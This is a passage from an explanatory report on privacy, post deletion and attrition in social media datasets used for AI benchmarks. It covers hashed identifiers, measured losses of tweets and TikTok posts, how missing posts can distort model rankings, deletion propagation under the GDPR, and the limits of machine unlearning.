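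Both papers propose defences, but each would make benchmarks harder to use. In the 2020 scheme, volunteers let a system delete some of their harmless posts as decoys. With two decoys for every damaging post, the classifier's F-score fell to 42%. The decoys would also disappear from datasets, adding to attrition. In the 2017 scheme, the platform hides every post from time to time, so that an observer can't tell a hidden post from a deleted one. With 95% of posts visible at any moment, an observer who assumed that a post missing for 90 days had been deleted would be right less than 20% of the time. But a team hydrating 40,000 posts would find about 2,000 missing on average, even if nobody had deleted anything.

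A dataset builder cannot set up either defence alone. But she can release the list only to people who give their names, which at least discourages them from using it to look for deletions.

### When the label gives something away

After quiet_heron deletes his post, the row "zq40a1, family, test" stays in the file. The label "family" is not very sensitive, but if it were "health", the row would still record that the person who wrote that post had written about a health problem, and someone could look up the username in an archive. This is one reason to treat the identifier as personal data even after the post is deleted.

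The labels in the Google study are more revealing. Its model assigned about 442,000 posts to the topic of harassment, which includes stalking and sexual abuse. In tests, 95.2% of the posts that the model labelled as harassment were about it, and at that rate about 21,000 of the 442,000 labels would be wrong. If someone deletes a post about a stalker, the label remains as a record that they wrote one. If the label is wrong, the deleted text is no longer available to correct it.

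The builder can make her labels less specific or drop the health category. She could also keep the labels of the test posts private. Recipients would hydrate the posts, run their models and send her the predictions, and she would return a score. This prevents strangers from seeing those labels and makes it harder for developers to train on them, but she has to run the scoring service for as long as anyone uses the benchmark.

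### Hashed identifiers, derived features and restricted access

Hashing identifiers before release does little to conceal which Reddit posts a dataset contains. A hash function turns an identifier into a string of characters that nobody can turn back directly. However, CAT4SMR's *Data Capture Field Notes* explains that Reddit numbers its posts in one global sequence. An attacker can hash every possible number and look for matches. At ten million hashes a second, a rate within reach of an ordinary computer, the attacker could check a billion identifiers in under two minutes.

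Adding a secret key to the hash calculation stops this attack, but it also prevents honest recipients from recovering the identifiers and hydrating the posts. Keyed hashes are still useful inside a private dataset, where the builder can use them to find a row when someone asks for erasure.

Derived features are numbers calculated from posts, such as word counts or embeddings. Stanford's *Reddit User and Subreddit Embeddings* gives each user a list of 300 numbers, and people who post in similar forums get similar lists. The lists contain no words, but someone whose list closely matches those of regular posters on an addiction forum may well post there too. Releasing only features also limits what other researchers can test. The advice benchmark would be useless as a table of word counts because a language model needs the text of a post.

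Controlled access ranges in strictness from a form to a secure environment, such as a locked room. The least strict kind is the gate on *reddit-subreddits*, a Hugging Face dataset about forums, where users log in, share their contact details and accept some conditions. The German corpus for linguists, which also publishes its identifiers, has a stricter system that lets registered academics search the texts through a website.

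| Form of release | What recipients can do | After a user deletes a post | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Test any model at once | Every copy keeps the post | Nobody knows who has copies |
| Identifiers | Test any model, if the platform gives them access | Teams that hydrate later don't get it, but the identifier and label remain | Old archives may still supply the text |
| Hashed identifiers | Check for overlap with posts they already have, unless the hash has a secret key | The hash and label remain | Easy to reverse without a key, impossible to hydrate with one |
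| Derived features | Test only methods that use those features | The features remain in every copy | Features can reveal a person's interests or problems |
| Controlled access | Test models on the builder's conditions | The builder can delete it for everyone, if no copies have left | The builder pays for access and decides who gets it |

The researcher could publish identifiers and labels for the money, work and family posts, and keep the health posts on her university's computers for approved teams. Some other researchers would then report scores on both parts, and some only on the public part. Sorting posts by main topic would put quiet_heron's post in the public part under "family", although it also mentions his sister's drinking, so the researcher would have to sort posts by everything they disclose.

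## Rebuilding a dataset from identifiers and measuring what is missing

A team that rebuilds the advice benchmark from post identifiers gets only the posts that Reddit still supplies on that day. If Reddit denies the team access or closes its API, the team cannot retrieve any of the benchmark.

### How many tweets disappeared

Most measurements of attrition were made on Twitter before or shortly after it ended free API access in 2023. They reflect how users behaved and how strictly Twitter policed accounts at the time, so they are at best a rough guide to X today.

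For *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, Arkaitz Zubiaga collected tweets in real time about 30 events between 2012 and 2016, including Hurricane Sandy and the Paris attacks. In May 2016 he tried to fetch all 147 million tweets again from their identifiers and retrieved 81.4% of them, but less than 70% for some of the older events. He also cites another team's finding that 27.3% of the 2011 TREC dataset had become unavailable within six months.

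Zubiaga then checked whether the surviving tweets resembled the originals. He found no statistically significant difference in word frequencies and concluded that the text was still largely representative. The metadata was less representative. Even in the 2016 datasets, which were less than four months old, 77% of the surviving tweets had a different retweet count. Hydration therefore can't recover how popular a tweet was when it was collected, even if the tweet is still available.

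Tweets from 2020 disappeared faster. In *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, Elmas (2023) randomly sampled 3.48 million tweets posted in 2020 from an Internet Archive collection of 1% of all tweets. The collection keeps tweets that users later delete. When Elmas tried to fetch the sampled tweets in October 2021, only 61% were available, although all were less than two years old.

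In *The End of the Rehydration Era*, Assenmacher, Sen and colleagues reviewed 45 datasets that researchers use to train and test programs for detecting abusive language or bots, and tried to rebuild 31 of them. In the median abusive-language dataset, 69% of the tweets were still available, and in the median bot dataset, 75% of the accounts were. In one dataset of political bots, none of the bots were still available.

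They also found that missing tweets can become available again. Between early 2022 and March 2023, 11,859 tweets disappeared from the abusive-language datasets, but 5,343 that had been missing came back, possibly because Twitter had reinstated banned users. Two teams that each retrieve 70% of a dataset may therefore have different posts.

Küpfer (2024), in *Non-random Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, compared how many tweets could still be retrieved from datasets on sensitive and ordinary subjects. He found 50 papers in seven political science journals that analysed the content of tweets, but only 16 came with usable identifiers. Six of those 16 concerned disinformation, hate speech, violence, terrorism or bots, which he classed as sensitive. In May 2023 he tried to fetch up to 10,000 tweets from each dataset. On average, 78% were available in the ordinary datasets and 36% in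 the sensitive ones. The average publication year was 2020 for both groups, so age doesn't explain the difference. However, the sensitive group contained only six datasets.

At the other extreme, *Implications of construction decisions in keyword-based networks* (2025) reports that 8,616 of 10,000 tweets by members of parliament in various countries were still accessible in April 2023.

### TikTok in 2025 and 2026

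The newest measurements come from TikTok. For *PoliTok-DE*, Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues (2025) collected 743,588 posts about Germany's February 2025 federal election and released their identifiers. When they checked the posts again in June 2026, 39.7% were missing. They inferred from TikTok's status codes that creators had deleted or hidden about two thirds of the missing posts, and that TikTok had removed or restricted the rest.

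By that estimate, TikTok had taken down 13% of all the posts, whereas it reports removing fewer than 1% of videos in any quarter for breaking its rules. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first covers political posts over 16 months and includes some that TikTok had only age-restricted or blocked in certain countries. The researchers collected posts four days after they were posted and missed any that disappeared sooner, so the full loss must have been higher than 39.7%.

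Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, avoided that delay by running an automated test account and recording each video as TikTok recommended it. By 4 March 2025, 23.3% of the videos they had recorded in January and February were no longer available. Roughly a third or more of the missing videos had been played over 100,000 times, so the losses weren't limited to uploads that nobody had watched.

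### Which posts go missing

In each of these studies, some kinds of post disappeared more often than others, so a rebuilt dataset would contain a different mix of posts from the original.

| Study | Posts that disappeared more often | Still available | Compared with | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elmas | Tweets about QAnon, a conspiracy theory | 15% | Random tweets from 2020 | 61% |
| Assenmacher and colleagues | Abusive tweets (median) | 54% | All tweets in the same datasets (median) | 69% |
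| Küpfer | Tweets in sensitive datasets | 36% | Tweets in other datasets | 78% |
| Bekavac and Mayer | Political TikTok videos | 54% | Other TikTok videos | 79% |
| Ruiz and colleagues | Election posts mentioning the AfD, a right-wing party | 54% | Other election posts | 65% |

The AfD percentages follow from the party's share of all posts (42.6%) and of missing posts (49.8%). The figure for political videos is the least certain, because it comes from one account and the overall loss implies that only about one video in ten was political.

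Suspensions explain much of the pattern on Twitter. When Twitter suspended an account, all of its tweets disappeared, including those that broke no rule. Elmas traced 54% of missing tweets to suspensions, 34% to deletions by their authors and 10% to accounts that users had made private. The proportions varied by subject, and suspensions accounted for only 16% of the missing tweets about the television series Game of Thrones.

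Losses like these can erase a published finding. Küpfer tried to repeat Taegyoon Kim's 2023 study of violent political tweets around the 2020 American election. Kim had published 215,923 identifiers, but in November 2022 Küpfer could retrieve only 35,552 tweets, or 16.5%. Kim had found that violent tweets mentioned women politicians more than men, after allowing for party, office and number of followers. In the rebuilt data, that effect was close to zero. Mentions of Mike Pence, then the vice-president, had almost vanished. Küpfer's paper gives conflicting accounts of whether tweets mentioning women or men disappeared more often. Either way, a team with only the rebuilt data would have concluded that Kim was wrong.

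Küpfer also applied Zubiaga's test of word frequencies to the violent tweets and, unlike Zubiaga, found that the text differed. Zubiaga's result may hold for sports and natural disasters but not for threats.

Losing many posts doesn't always change a study's conclusion. Elmas rebuilt a dataset of tweets about immigration and recovered 57% of them. Only 46% of the tweets that described immigrants as a threat were recovered, compared with about 65% of those that described them as heroes or victims, but "threat" was still the most common of the three descriptions.

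For the advice benchmark, the missing posts would include many that their authors regretted. These might be easier for a model to label if they are longer and more detailed, or harder if they mix several problems together. The Twitter and TikTok studies don't show which is true, because none of them measured how well models did on the posts that later disappeared.

### How attrition can put the wrong model first

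Suppose 15% of the benchmark's 40,000 posts are no longer available, and the missing posts were harder to label. Model A labels 80% of the 34,000 surviving posts correctly and would have labelled 60% of the 6,000 missing ones correctly. A team that rebuilds the benchmark would report 80% accuracy, but the model's accuracy on the full set would be 77% (27,200 + 3,600 = 30,800 correct out of 40,000).

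The size of the error depends on how many posts are missing and how different they are:

error = share missing × (score on survivors − score on missing posts)

With 15% of the posts missing and a 20-point difference between the missing and remaining posts, the error is 0.15 × 20, or 3 points. If the missing posts had been as easy as the others, the error would be zero, however many were missing. If 40% had been missing, as in the German election data, the same difference would produce an error of 8 points.

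A three-point difference can be larger than the gap between rival models. Suppose model B's developers tested it on the day of release, when all the posts were available, and it scored 78.5%. A year later, model A scores 80% on the posts that remain and appears to lead by 1.5 points. On the full set, A would score 77%, 1.5 points behind B. The usual margin of error doesn't account for the missing posts, and with 34,000 posts the standard error is only about 0.2 points.

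The team that tested A can't correct A's score for the missing posts because it knows only how many there are. A's score on the full dataset could be anywhere from 68%, if it got every missing post wrong, to 83%, if it got every one right. B's score falls well inside that range.

Attrition also changes the mix of labels. In one dataset that Assenmacher and colleagues rebuilt, 61% of the harmless tweets were still available but only 39% of the abusive ones. If a test set began with equal numbers of each and shrank at those rates, abusive tweets would fall from 50% to 39% of the total. The accuracy of a program that labeled every tweet harmless would then rise from 50% to 61%.

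### When the channel itself closes

Until 2023, academics could retrieve up to 10 million tweets a month from Twitter for free. On 2 February that year, Twitter announced that free access to its API would end a week later, as Gizmodo (2023) reported. It launched paid plans in March and then began cutting researchers off, according to The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023). The basic plan cost $100 a month for 10,000 tweets, and the top plans cost between $42,000 and $210,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab. Assenmacher and colleagues calculated that rebuilding all the abusive-language datasets stored only as identifiers would now cost $4,500 and take 45 months. Many of those tweets were still on Twitter, but few research groups could wait that long to retrieve them.

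Small datasets have since become cheaper to rebuild. In April 2026, X replaced its $200 and $5,000 monthly plans with payment by use (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Under the new pricing, X charges half a cent for each post it returns and nothing for posts it can't return. Rebuilding the version of the benchmark made from X posts would therefore cost at most $200 (40,000 × $0.005), compared with $600 over three months on the old $200 plan. If only 34,000 posts were left, it would cost $170.

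Large collections are no more affordable than before. The 280 million election tweets that GW Libraries holds would cost $1.4 million, and because X caps the pay-per-use plan at 3 million posts a month, retrieving them would take nearly eight years. Commercial users need a separate enterprise plan, so a company can't assume it will pay the same $200 as a university.

When a research tool closes, identifiers that depend on it can become useless even if the posts are still online. Plant (2021), in *COVID-19 UK Social Media Dataset for Public Health Research*, released identifiers for British Twitter and Facebook posts about the pandemic. The Facebook identifiers were CrowdTangle's own codes and could be hydrated only through its API, which became unavailable when Meta closed the tool. Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) page directs researchers to the Meta Content Library, but that library has its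 own identifiers and doesn't let researchers look up posts by their Facebook or Instagram identifiers. Bekavac and Mayer found this when they tried to match Instagram posts. If Plant had also published Facebook's own post identifiers, readers might have been able to open some of the posts in a browser.

ELI5, a dataset for training and testing models that write long answers, failed in another way. Its questions and answers come from Reddit forums such as r/explainlikeimfive. Hugging Face's *ELI5* (2020) download script used a list of identifiers to select posts from Pushshift's monthly files. Those files went offline in 2023, and the script now stops with an error message. Hugging Face marks the dataset as defunct and blames Reddit's new API terms. While the script worked, it could also supply posts that users had deleted.

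The text of ELI5 is still available, although the official script no longer works. Another Hugging Face page has a copy taken from the data-sharing site Kaggle, with 272,634 training examples, the same number as in the official r/explainlikeimfive training set. The closure therefore did not stop people who were willing to use an unofficial copy.

### What each remedy costs

The easiest remedy is to report coverage, which takes a few minutes but only warns readers that posts are missing. Zubiaga recommends that anyone who rebuilds a dataset state what percentage they retrieved. For the advice benchmark, a useful report would give the retrieval date and the number of posts retrieved under each label, since an overall figure of 85% could hide the loss of most of the health posts.

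Assenmacher and colleagues ask researchers to report which identifiers they retrieved. This makes studies easier to compare, but it also publicly reveals which posts have disappeared. Teams would do better to publish how many they retrieved and exchange the lists privately.

Scoring every model on the same surviving posts corrects the ranking in the example above. Zubiaga notes that organisers of competitions on Twitter data already did this by scoring all entries on the tweets still available when the competition ended. If B got 27,800 of the 34,000 surviving posts right, it would score 81.8%, ahead of A's 80%. Its developers can calculate this without rerunning B if they kept its answer to each post. If they published only the total, someone has to rerun B, which may be impossible if it is a commercial model that its owner has withdrawn.

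The new ranking applies only to posts that people left online, so a model that was unusually good at labelling deleted posts would lose its advantage. On Reddit, where users can edit posts, the teams need to check that they have the same text as well as the same identifiers.

Unlike the other teams, the builder can measure how well models did on the deleted posts. Before she erases a post and the models' answers to it, she can add each answer to that model's running total of right and wrong answers. After 6,000 deletions, she would know that model A had got 3,600 of the missing posts right, without keeping any of them. This takes almost no effort, but it works only for models she tested before the posts disappeared.

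Reweighting makes the remaining posts in a depleted group count for more. Suppose 2,000 of the benchmark's original 6,000 health posts survive, along with 32,000 of its 34,000 other posts. Model A gets 64% of the surviving health posts right and 81% of the others, which gives the same 80% overall. Weighting each group by its original share gives 0.15 × 64 + 0.85 × 81, or about 78.5%. That removes half of the 3-point error. The other half remains because the missing posts were harder than surviving posts with the same label, which weighting by label cannot reveal.

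Küpfer tried a similar correction on Kim's data. He resampled the surviving tweets 1,000 times to restore the original balance of party and gender. The estimate for women no longer differed significantly from Kim's, but it was much less precise. He could do this only because Kim had published the original proportions. A builder who expects attrition should therefore publish the number of posts in each group at release. Reweighting can't help when a whole group is missing, as in the dataset that lost all its bots.

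The most thorough remedy is for the dataset's builder to test everyone's models in a secure environment on her own server. She can then run all the models on the same posts on the same day, and recalculate every score from the stored answers after each deletion. *SURGE*, a benchmark of social media sentiment, instead stores the text with each numbered version, so each score applies to a fixed set of posts. *SURGE* (2026) asks authors to cite the version they used.

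Running a server costs the most, because someone has to maintain it, perhaps for ten years. If a company won't hand over its model and the builder sends it the posts over the internet instead, she needs the company to agree not to keep the posts or train on them. The benchmark also depends on her. If her funding ends, everyone loses access at once, as users did when CrowdTangle shut down.

### Does reproducibility justify sharing the text?

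Some researchers think these remedies are too weak. Elmas urges people to collect posts as they appear and share the full data. Almost a quarter of the 50 papers Küpfer examined had published the text of tweets, which he says technically broke Twitter's rules. These were also the only papers that others could check without paying for the API.

Their case is strongest for studies like Kim's. Nobody can collect the tweets of the 2020 election again, and the public has good reason to want reliable findings about threats to politicians. Küpfer estimates that 53% of the missing tweets disappeared because Twitter suspended the accounts. Withholding those tweets does little to respect the users' wishes, since they may have wanted to keep them online. But users' own actions account for the other 47%, and on TikTok creators withdrew about two thirds of the missing posts. Sharing the full text would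 expose those people too.

An open download also makes the text available to far more people than need it to check a study. Küpfer needed access to Kim's tweets, but they didn't have to be public. Assenmacher and colleagues recommend giving out full data on request, under conditions such as not passing it on or contacting the people in it. When they requested datasets themselves, 17 of the 21 authors they contacted replied within days and supplied the files. Küpfer, however, tried to get the original data from Kim and failed.

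An institution would be a more dependable source than an author contacted by email. While academic access was still free, the German National Library began archiving German-language tweets to make them available within its own systems. X limits the sharing of full text, so such a library would still need X's permission or a law that overrides the contract.

Researchers can check some studies without the text of the posts. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on X, comes with the timing, engagement and source-reliability figures behind every analysis. Its dataset contains no text or profiles, and hashes replace the identifiers. Other researchers can redo the calculations, but they can't check whether the original data was right. Küpfer suggests hashing the text, which would let others rerun some analyses on the hashed words. Neither method would suit the advice benchmark,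 which needs readable posts.

The benchmark has less need to be reproducible than Kim's study, because it exists to compare models and another 40,000 requests for help would do that just as well. If half the posts disappear, the researcher can collect new ones and test the models again, which takes some labelling and computing time. Publishing the text would save her that time but put quiet_heron and his sister at risk.

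## Keeping releases and trained models in step with deletions

After the researcher publishes her identifiers and labels, 12 other teams hydrate quiet_heron's post, and some of them may train models on it. The text is also on her university's server. When he deletes the post, someone has to pass the deletion on to every copy, a task known as deletion propagation. Reddit says it notifies its paying licensees when users delete posts, but the researcher isn't one of them, so she has to look for deletions herself.

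### A maintenance routine

How often she should check for deletions depends on how old the posts are. Most of the deletions Reagle recorded came within the first day or week, so a dataset of new posts needs daily checks at first. Posts that were already six weeks old at collection disappear more slowly. If users delete 2,000 of the 40,000 posts in a year, that averages five or six a day.

| Frequency of checks | Longest wait before a check finds a deletion | Deleted posts still listed just before a check | Yearly cost for a benchmark of X posts |
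|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1 day | 5 or 6 | $73,000 |
| Weekly | 7 days | 38 | $10,400 |
| Monthly | 31 days | 167 | $2,400 |
| Quarterly | 92 days | 500 | $800 |

The costs assume X's price of half a cent per post and would fall slightly as posts disappeared. On Reddit, each check is free and takes about four minutes, so she has little excuse for checking less than once a week. Her routine could have six steps:

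1. Request every post again by its identifier. If a post doesn't come back, try again the next day, because an outage can look like a deletion.
2. Delete the text, identifier, label and stored model answers for every post that has gone. If a post has changed, replace the text and check the label.
3. Publish the remaining identifiers as a new snapshot, with a version number, a date and the number of posts under each label.
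4. Take the previous snapshot offline, but leave a page that explains why and links to the new one.
5. Record the change in a public log.
6. Send the new file to every registered team, and ask them to delete any post that isn't in it and confirm within two weeks.

The deletion log is easy to get wrong. An entry such as "zq40a1, family, deleted 3 March" would preserve the deleted identifier and label, and would let strangers look up the post in an archive. "Snapshot 8: 38 posts removed, 9 of them about family" records the change without identifying anyone.

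Keeping old snapshots online causes the same problem, because anyone can compare snapshots 7 and 8 and list the posts that were removed. Taking snapshot 7 down makes it harder to repeat results that teams published on it, but the researcher can recalculate the scores of models whose answers she kept. She should also send teams the whole new file instead of a list of deletions, although a team that kept its old file could still work out what had changed.

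A dataset maintainer's emails about a new release won't reach someone who got the file from a colleague. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) proposes a central repository that would archive datasets and track changes and withdrawals. Anyone with an old file who checked the repository could find out that a newer one had replaced it.

### Twitter's continuously updated dataset

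Twitter tried to pass on deletions almost immediately in a dataset it released for the 2020 RecSys Challenge, a competition on recommender systems. *Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Ktena and colleagues, 2020) describes about 160 million training examples, each pairing a tweet with a user. Competitors had to predict whether the user would like, reply to, retweet or quote the tweet. Another 40 million examples from the following week were for validation and testing.

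Twitter ran both the platform and the dataset, so it could tell which tweets had been deleted without requesting each one again. When someone deleted a tweet or an account, or made the account private, Twitter removed the data from the public download. Participants in the competition had to make the same changes to the files they had already downloaded, and Twitter planned to give them a list of deleted tweets and users. Even the test set changed during the competition. Belli and colleagues accepted that reproducible research needs a fixed dataset, but put users' choices first.

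Twitter hashed the tweet and user identifiers so that contestants couldn't use them to look up the text through its API. But it also gave them the text, encoded as the numbers that BERT, a language model, uses for words and parts of words. BERT's vocabulary is public, so a short program can turn most of those numbers back into readable text. Belli and colleagues acknowledged that someone could fully reconstruct the dataset and probably would, but they hoped the encoding would at least discourage misuse.

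The release was therefore closer to a raw archive than to a list of identifiers. Because of the hashing, competitors trying to respect deletions couldn't check through the API whether a tweet still existed and had to rely on Twitter's list of deleted tweets. That list could also be misused to pick out the deleted tweets in an old copy.

Belli and colleagues thought deletions were very unlikely to shrink such a large dataset by a meaningful amount. That was reasonable for the length of a competition but probably wrong over a longer period, because a large dataset can lose the same share of its posts as a small one. Elmas found that 39% of a random sample of tweets from 2020 were unavailable by October 2021. At that rate, the training set would have lost about 62 million examples.

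### SURGE's numbered versions

SURGE, the 2026 sentiment benchmark, covers 817,442 posts from Twitter, Reddit and Meta's Threads about 67 public events. It divides each event into periods of six hours, twelve hours or a day. For each period, it gives the number of posts and their average sentiment, with each post scored as 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative. Models forecast how these two numbers will change, and some also read up to nine posts from each period.

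*SURGE* contradicts itself about whether its releases include the text of the posts. Its maintenance notes refer to text stored in each version and tell users that they don't need to hydrate anything themselves. Elsewhere, it repeatedly states that no posts are redistributed and that users fetch the text with a hydration script.

The second account is almost certainly correct. It appears in their ethics statement, their licence terms and an itemised list of what they release, which marks post text as "not redistributed". The maintenance notes may describe an earlier plan. A team that uses one numbered version therefore gets a fixed list of posts and fixed numbers to forecast, but the post text it can fetch depends on when it tries.

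Teams should also ignore the advice that they don't need to hydrate, since the posts they have already fetched won't update themselves.

The makers call their post identifiers "anonymized", which is misleading, because they expect users to retrieve the posts with them.

For each new version, the maintainers request every post again. They drop posts that users have deleted or made private, or that the platform has removed, along with any links to them from replies and reposts. They also publish a changelog that, without exposing anyone, gives the number of posts lost since the previous version and the total number of removal requests granted.

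They don't say how often they will publish a new version. If they did so every quarter, the longest time that a deleted post could stay on the current list would be:

longest time = days between checks + days needed to publish

Suppose the maintainers check every post on 1 July and a user deletes one a minute later. They won't notice until the next check on 1 October, 92 days later. If publishing the updated list takes a week, the post's identifier stays on the current list for 99 days. For a deletion at a random moment in that quarter, the average delay would be 53 days (46 + 7). Teams that then have two weeks to update their own files could keep the text for up to 113 days.

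That limit applies only to the current version. Researchers who want to repeat a result need the version it came from, so old versions have to stay available, and a deleted post's identifier can remain in them indefinitely.

A quarterly schedule would also be too slow for individual deletion requests, which SURGE's maintainers say they will honour in the next version. If someone in Europe asked on 2 July, the GDPR would normally require an answer by 2 August. If the owner of an X account asked, the maintainers would have to delete any stored copy within 24 hours. To meet these deadlines, they would need to publish an extra version, or at least remove the post from the current list straight away.

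Some information about a deleted post may remain in the average sentiment scores. SURGE's data on China's Chang'e 6 Moon mission has only 75 posts for 93 six-hour periods, so many periods probably contain a single post, whose score is also the average. The maintainers would have to recalculate the averages to remove that score, and they don't mention doing so in their maintenance notes. A single score about a Moon mission is unlikely to harm anyone, but the same design would be riskier for posts about illness.

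| | Twitter's 2020 dataset | SURGE |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the release | Yes, in BERT's numbers | No, users fetch it |
| Identifiers | Hashed, so users can't look up a tweet directly | Usable for fetching posts |
| Who finds the deletions | Twitter | The maintainers, or any user who checks |
| When the current release changes | Soon after the deletion | At the next version |
| If maintenance stops | Every copy keeps the deleted text | New users still can't get deleted posts from the platform |

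Twitter's design honoured deletions faster while the company maintained it, but SURGE's would do less harm if its maintainers stopped maintaining it. The researcher's grant will run out and she has no direct feed of deletions, so she would do better to copy SURGE's design, check for deletions every week and withdraw old versions.

### The notices that Reddit sends its licensees

PPC Land, citing Reddit's complaint against Anthropic, reports that licensees must connect to Reddit's Compliance API, through which they receive its notices. Reddit alleges that licensed AI companies can get its archive only through this API, according to a legal analysis on LexBlog.

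Reddit says on its help pages that it notifies licensees of deletions "in real-time" and can cut off a partner it believes is ignoring them. This account comes from Saltman's *Reddit Sells Your Posts to Train AI. How to Make It Stop*, which promotes a tool for deleting posts.

If the system works as Reddit describes, a licensee could learn of quiet_heron's deletion within seconds and remove the post from its stored data and search answers the same day. But Reddit earns money from licences, so it has a reason to present them as good for users. Its description also doesn't show how quickly licensees act or whether Reddit checks that they do. Published audits would make the description easier to believe.

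A licensee that wants to comply with a deletion notice has to find every copy of the deleted post. Before training a model, a company usually cleans its data, removes duplicates and merges files from many sources. If it discarded the post identifiers during this process, it can't easily match the notice to the text in the merged file.

The notices don't cover other people's posts. Saltman points out that if someone quoted quiet_heron's question in a reply, the reply stays online and licensed after quiet_heron deletes the question.

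Saltman advises users to overwrite their posts with random words, wait a few weeks and only then delete them, because scrapers keep the last version they saw. This may work against scrapers that revisit posts, but Pushshift didn't save later edits, so its copy would still have the original. A team that hydrated a benchmark during those weeks would receive random words labelled "family", so the researcher's script needs to check for edited posts as well as missing ones.

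A notice also can't remove a post from a model that has already trained on it. Pixel Envy expects that AI companies won't retrain their models every time someone deletes a post, and considers it unfair to imply to users that their deleted posts can't end up in AI models. Reddit sought more than notices when it sued Anthropic, asking that the company delete every model and dataset that contains Reddit content, according to The Decoder.

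### When a model contains personal data

quiet_heron's rights against a model's developer depend partly on whether the model itself contains his personal data. The EDPB addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge each case separately.

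A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data about a person directly from it is insignificant, and so is the chance of obtaining that data by asking it questions, intentionally or not. In assessing both, the developer has to consider every method that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner had argued five months earlier that large language models don't store personal data at all, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only mathematical relationships between them. That fairly describes what happens to most training text, but models can memorise some passages and repeat them word for word. If a chatbot repeated quiet_heron's post to his sister, it would hardly matter to her that the developer had stored it as numbers. The EDPB's approach handles that case better, although it requires developers to show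 that extraction is very unlikely, which is difficult.

For the advice posts, the answer depends largely on what a model produces. A classifier that can output only "money", "work", "family" or "health" can't reproduce a post. It might still give higher confidence scores to posts it was trained on than to new ones, which could help an attacker guess whether quiet_heron's post was in the training set. The EDPB lists this kind of attack among those developers should test for. A chatbot fine-tuned to write replies to the same posts is riskier because it can produce whole sentences.

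The EDPB also considered what happens when a developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same developer uses it, regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes that use unlawful too.
- If another company uses such a model, it should first make an appropriate check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully.
- If the developer makes the model genuinely anonymous and its later use involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use, and the unlawful training doesn't affect it.

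The last rule could let a developer benefit from data it had no right to use, but the developer remains responsible for the training itself. Regulators can fine the developer, restrict its processing or order it to erase the data it processed unlawfully. Where necessary and proportionate, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model.

If a team had a valid legal ground when it trained a model in January, that training doesn't become unlawful just because a Reddit user deletes his post in March. But if the model can reproduce the post, the team is still processing his data each time it uses the model, and he can object or ask for erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR.

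### Retraining and machine unlearning

The surest way to remove a post's influence is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. A small classifier trained on 40,000 short posts may take minutes or hours to retrain, so the researcher could do this every quarter. Retraining a large language model can take months and cost many millions of dollars, and no company will do that for one post. But a company can leave deleted posts out when it trains its next model. The old model stays in use until the company retires it, and if the company has published it for download, other people can keep using it indefinitely.

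Machine unlearning methods try to remove the effect of some training data without retraining from scratch. One approach, from Bourtoule and colleagues' *Machine Unlearning* (2021), is to prepare for deletions before training by splitting the data into separate parts, then to train a model on each part and combine the models' answers. When someone deletes a post, only the model trained on it needs retraining.

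Suppose the researcher splits her 40,000 posts into 20 parts of 2,000. One deletion then requires about a twentieth of the work of full retraining. If ten deletions fall at random, they will affect about eight of the 20 parts:

20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 8

If she waited and handled a quarter's 500 deletions together, they would almost certainly affect all 20 models, so she would save nothing. The method therefore suits a builder who acts on each request as it arrives. It also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only 2,000 posts.

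Other methods adjust a finished model so that it performs badly on the unwanted text while keeping its other abilities. These methods take much less computing for large language models, but they may hide the text instead of removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that after unlearning of this kind, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Storing the models' numbers less precisely, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83% without showing the models the forgotten text again.

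Developers can also add a filter that stops a chatbot from repeating a particular passage. That would protect quiet_heron from people who use the chatbot through the company's website, but would leave the model unchanged.

Saltman (2026) tells Reddit users that a finished model can't unlearn a single comment. That is too absolute for small models, which developers can simply retrain without the comment. Users can sensibly assume it of large language models, though, because developers can rarely show them that their words have been removed.

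### How much deletion harms a classifier

Developers might resist deletions because they fear their models will get worse. In *Delete My Account*, Dam, Henzl and Klausner (2023) tested this with four kinds of classifier on four datasets, ranging from 830 breast examination records to 30,162 census records. They deleted increasing shares of the records, trained the classifiers on the rest and compared the results with those from the full data.

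When they deleted records at random, scores fluctuated but usually fell only moderately unless they removed nearly everything. They also made some people more likely to leave, for example by doubling high earners' chance of deletion in a dataset used to predict income. This did more damage, especially in the larger datasets, but the effect was mostly negligible until about 20% of the records were gone. In one housing dataset, some classifiers did slightly better when owners of expensive homes were more likely to leave than when deletions were random.

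These results suggest that a classifier trained on the advice posts could lose 15% of them without much harm. However, Dam and colleagues had no data on who asks for erasure, so they had to invent the deletion patterns. Their datasets were tables of facts such as age and income, with no social media text. Real losses can also exceed 20% and be more uneven. In one of the abusive-language datasets that Assenmacher and colleagues rebuilt, 61% of the abusive tweets were gone.

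Dam and colleagues also appear to have tested each classifier on records from the same reduced dataset it was trained on. If so, the scores would be little guide to how well the classifiers worked for people who had left the dataset. If most users who post about abuse later delete their posts, a classifier trained on the remaining posts might miss new posts about abuse while its test score stayed high. The researcher could check for this by measuring accuracy separately for each kind of problem.

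A single post contributes almost nothing to a large language model's overall ability, so the developer can't reasonably cite quality as a reason to keep it in the next training run. The model may still have memorised the post, though, so the developer can't use its small effect as proof that the model no longer contains it.

### What a builder can promise

The researcher can promise only what she controls. With weekly checks, a second attempt the next day and back-ups that expire after 60 days, she could truthfully post this notice in the forums:

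- "If you delete your post on Reddit, we will remove it from our working files and our current list within eight days, and from our back-ups within another 60."
- "We will ask every team registered with us to delete its copy within two weeks. We can't make them do it, but we will stop sending data to teams that don't confirm."
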